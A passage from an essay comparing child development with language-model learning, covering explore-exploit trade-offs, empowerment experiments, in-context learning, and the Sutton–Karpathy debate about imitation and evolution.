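Sam could drop the ball to see if it bounced, but the network trained on his camera footage could learn only from recordings of what he had already done. Children choose many of their own experiments, as the work with blicket machines shows, so they have to decide when to try something that may be worse in order to learn about it and when to use what already works. Engineers call this the trade-off between exploring and exploiting.

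Suppose your usual restaurant is worth 7 points out of 10. A new one has a 20 per cent chance of being worth 9 and an 80 per cent chance of being worth 4. If you have one dinner left in town, the new place is worth 5 on average, so you should go to the usual one. If you have *n* dinners left, you can try the new place once and keep going only if it is good:

0.2 × 9*n* + 0.8 × (4 + 7(*n* − 1)) = 7.4*n* − 2.4

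Always eating at the usual place gives a total of 7*n* over *n* dinners, so exploring is better if you have more than six dinners left. A child has more dinners ahead of her than her parents do, and other people pay for the bad ones. This gives her a good reason to explore more than they do, and it fits Gopnik's description of childhood as a protected time for trying things out.

Children don't explore at random either. In an experiment by Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz, an adult showed preschool children a toy with two levers. When the adult pressed both levers at once, so the children couldn't tell which lever did what, they played with the toy longer than when they had seen each lever work separately.

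A language model does not explore like this in pretraining, because it doesn't choose which text it sees next. In reinforcement learning it does explore in a limited way, but developers choose the problems and the rewards. A coding agent can also choose its own tests while it works. Even so, the model has no period like childhood, when exploring is its main activity.

### Ribbons, dimmers and star machines

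One way to make a machine explore is to reward it for finding something new. A well-known problem is that such a machine may watch television static forever and learn nothing useful, because the pattern on the screen is always new.

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, think children look for something better, which researchers call empowerment. It is the maximum mutual information between actions and their outcomes:

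empowerment = max [H(O) − H(O | A)]

H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, before you know which action somebody took. H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the action. The maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions. A light switch gives one bit, because knowing its position tells you whether the lamp is on or off. A dimmer with eight levels gives three bits. If every turn of the dimmer set the brightness at random, its empowerment would be zero, like that of the television static.

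Babies seem to enjoy this kind of control. In experiments from the 1970s, researchers tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot, so that kicking moved the mobile. Three-month-olds learned to kick to move it. In similar studies, babies kept acting after they had mostly stopped watching the result, glancing only to check that it still worked. They smiled and cooed when they caused the movement but not when it happened by itself. A 2023 study found that babies alternated between kicking and keeping still, which is a good way to find out what makes the mobile move but makes little sense if they only want to see it move.

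Yiu and colleagues tested older children and adults with three imaginary machines for making stars. A player drops a star into a small, medium or large slot, and another star comes out.

| Machine | Uncertainty before you know the slot | Uncertainty afterwards | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the same size | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Matches the size to the slot | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
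| Makes a random size | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |

The first study tested 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. After watching each machine work nine times, they had to make an extra small star using a new slot on one of the machines. The right choice was the machine that matched size to slot, and 46 per cent of children and 81 per cent of adults chose it, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. They then made hats of different sizes, and children chose a suitable slot 56 per cent of the time and adults 87 per cent.

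When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 49 per cent of the children and 75 per cent of the adults chose the one that gave both variety and control. Only 20 per cent of the children chose the random machine.

A second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. One controlled the size of the stars but made their brightness random, and the other controlled brightness but made size random. About 73 per cent of the children chose the first machine for making stars bigger, and 71 per cent chose the second for making them brighter. They had worked out which feature they could control with each machine and ignored the random variation.

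These experiments show that children recognise control and use it, but are weaker evidence that children seek it for its own sake. Anyone who has to make objects of different sizes needs a machine that can make them, whether or not they enjoy control. Play would be a better test, and when the children chose a machine to play with, they showed no clear preference among the three. The babies' behaviour with the ribbon is better evidence for the theory, since nobody had asked them to make anything.

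Yiu and colleagues describe the causal learning of language models as very limited, but they did not test any. Their description fits the earlier results better than it fits GPT-5's success with the nexiom machine. But GPT-5 was given a task to do with that machine, and the theory of empowerment is about what a learner does when nobody has set a task.

### Who is speaking?

A baby also has to decide which of the million words she hears each month to learn. *Eye contact may act as a learning "switch" for babies' brains* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of infants in Britain and Singapore. The study suggests that eye contact helps babies make this choice, possibly by synchronising their brain activity with the speaker's. If so, a baby learns from only some of the words she hears, and is even more efficient than the total suggests.

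It is less clear how much direct conversation children need. In studies of children learning English, speech addressed to them helped much more than speech they overheard. But Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech addressed to them, and they still learn their language.

In 2025 the BabyLM organisers tried to give models something like a conversation by letting a small model learn from a larger one, which could correct it or grade its work. In the winning entry, the small model completed stories, and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. But models trained only on text generally did better.

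That doesn't tell us much about parents. Llama graded finished stories, whereas a father can respond to what his daughter wants at that moment. When she says "poon", he can see which spoon she is reaching for, say the word properly and hand it to her. He also keeps her away from the stove while she explores, and he will be there to help again tomorrow, when she has forgotten half of what she learned.

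Frank suggests that interaction also helps models, since training on human feedback probably explains much of ChatGPT's success in conversation. But the raters were judging answers meant for strangers, and few could have known what the same model had got wrong the day before.

### What remains the next morning

When the child finds soil in the plant pot, her brain changes to store the discovery, and she may look inside the next pot before putting it on. A chatbot's weights usually stay fixed after its developers release it. If a user explains that her family calls the remote control "the dobber", the chatbot can use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation, because the explanation is in the text it is processing. It can't do this in a new conversation unless the software has saved a note about the word and adds it to the prompt. The developers may later train another version on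 some of these conversations, but in batches and often months afterwards.

Chatbots can learn from the text of a conversation, which is called in-context learning. Of the things they do, this most resembles a child's quick learning, but it depends on slower learning during training. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words couldn't reliably learn in context. They cite research on induction heads, parts of a network that detect when something has appeared before and predict that what followed it then will follow again. For example, if "the dobber" appeared a moment ago, an induction head makes "dobber" more likely after the next "the". Induction heads developed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least thirty times as many words as a five-year-old has heard.

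A language model can learn a new word very well from one example, but only after it has trained on several lifetimes' worth of reading. A toddler can learn a new word from a few examples after hearing less than a fiftieth as much language.

### Sutton's squirrel and Karpathy's zebra

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the two kinds of learning have almost nothing in common. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that infants do not learn by imitation. They wave their hands, move their eyes and make noises without anyone showing them which movements to make. In his view, all animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and human culture is a thin layer on top. He thinks someone who understood how a squirrel learns would be most of the way to understanding intelligence. Language models, he argues, learn what a person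 would say rather than what will happen.

The developmental evidence is against him on imitation. In one experiment that Yiu and colleagues describe, two-year-olds watched a hand push a toy car into a block, which turned on a light. Pushing it into another block did nothing. When asked to turn on the light, the children pushed the car into the right block. If the car had moved by itself, they looked towards the light in expectation but didn't try pushing the car. They had noticed the connection in both cases, but used it only after seeing a person do so. Until about the age of four, children rarely act on a connection between events unless they have seen someone else do it.

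Sutton could say that two-year-olds are no longer infants, and that a child who copies an action must still find out how to move her own arm. The second point is good. A baby who hears "ball" doesn't see what her mother's tongue is doing, so she babbles until she finds the movements that make the right sound. A language model also imitates, but in pretraining it always gets the action itself, which is the exact token it should have produced. Sutton is right about how babies learn to move, but he is wrong to leave imitation out of how they learn.

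Andrej Karpathy, one of the founders of OpenAI, replied to Sutton the following month in an essay called *Animals vs Ghosts*. He pointed out that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within an hour, which is too soon for it to have learned by trial and error. Evolution had supplied most of that ability before it was born. On this view, a child doesn't start from nothing either, and pretraining on text is a crude substitute for what evolution gave her. But Karpathy still distinguishes language models from children and other animals, and thinks of them as ghosts, made by imitating what people have written.

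His reply explains the zebra better than it explains the child's vocabulary. The human genome has about three billion letters, at two bits each, or 750 megabytes for the whole body. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Evolution therefore can't have set the brain's connections one by one, as pretraining sets a model's weights. It could only have passed on something much shorter, such as a plan for the brain, some reflexes and good rules for learning. It didn't pass on a particular language. A baby from Lima who grows up in Oslo will speak Norwegian, and she will learn it from a few million words a year.

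### The ten-year chess master

Even if a language model now knows more than a child, it matters that the model learned slowly, because the speed of learning is evidence about how a learner will do on problems it has not practised. Chen and colleagues argued that speed doesn't matter, since a chess player who took ten years to become a master plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of their chess, but if both players took up Go, most people would expect the one-year master to be better at it after a few months.

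If intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skill, as Chollet says, Chen and colleagues' answer does not address the question. Their answer works better if intelligence is defined as breadth of ability, though even that definition is supposed to include solving new problems.

The example is also less like a language model than it seems. The person who took ten years to reach mastery is still a slow learner afterwards, whereas a model may not be. After an enormous amount of training, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than a typical person on most levels of games that came without instructions. If slow training has produced a quick learner, the length of that training is a poor guide to how quickly the learner will pick up something new. This argument applies only to what fits into a conversation or a set of notes. It would be weaker for a skill that takes a person a year of daily practice, because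 the model's weights would not change in that time.

Chollet's definition doesn't clearly favour the child either, because it counts anything evolution gave her as a head start. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum says that today's AI "can start very dumb and become very smart", while people are intelligent from the start. If he is right, some of a child's efficiency is inherited rather than learned. Nobody knows how to measure that inheritance in the same units as trillions of words of text, so we can't yet use the definition to measure her lead.

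The difference in efficiency matters in practice wherever data are scarce. If a language has a few hundred speakers and little written text, no company can buy another trillion words of it to train a model. A model that already knows many other languages may still learn to use it fairly well from a dictionary and a grammar in its prompt. A child who grows up among its speakers will speak it by the age of five without a dictionary or a grammar.
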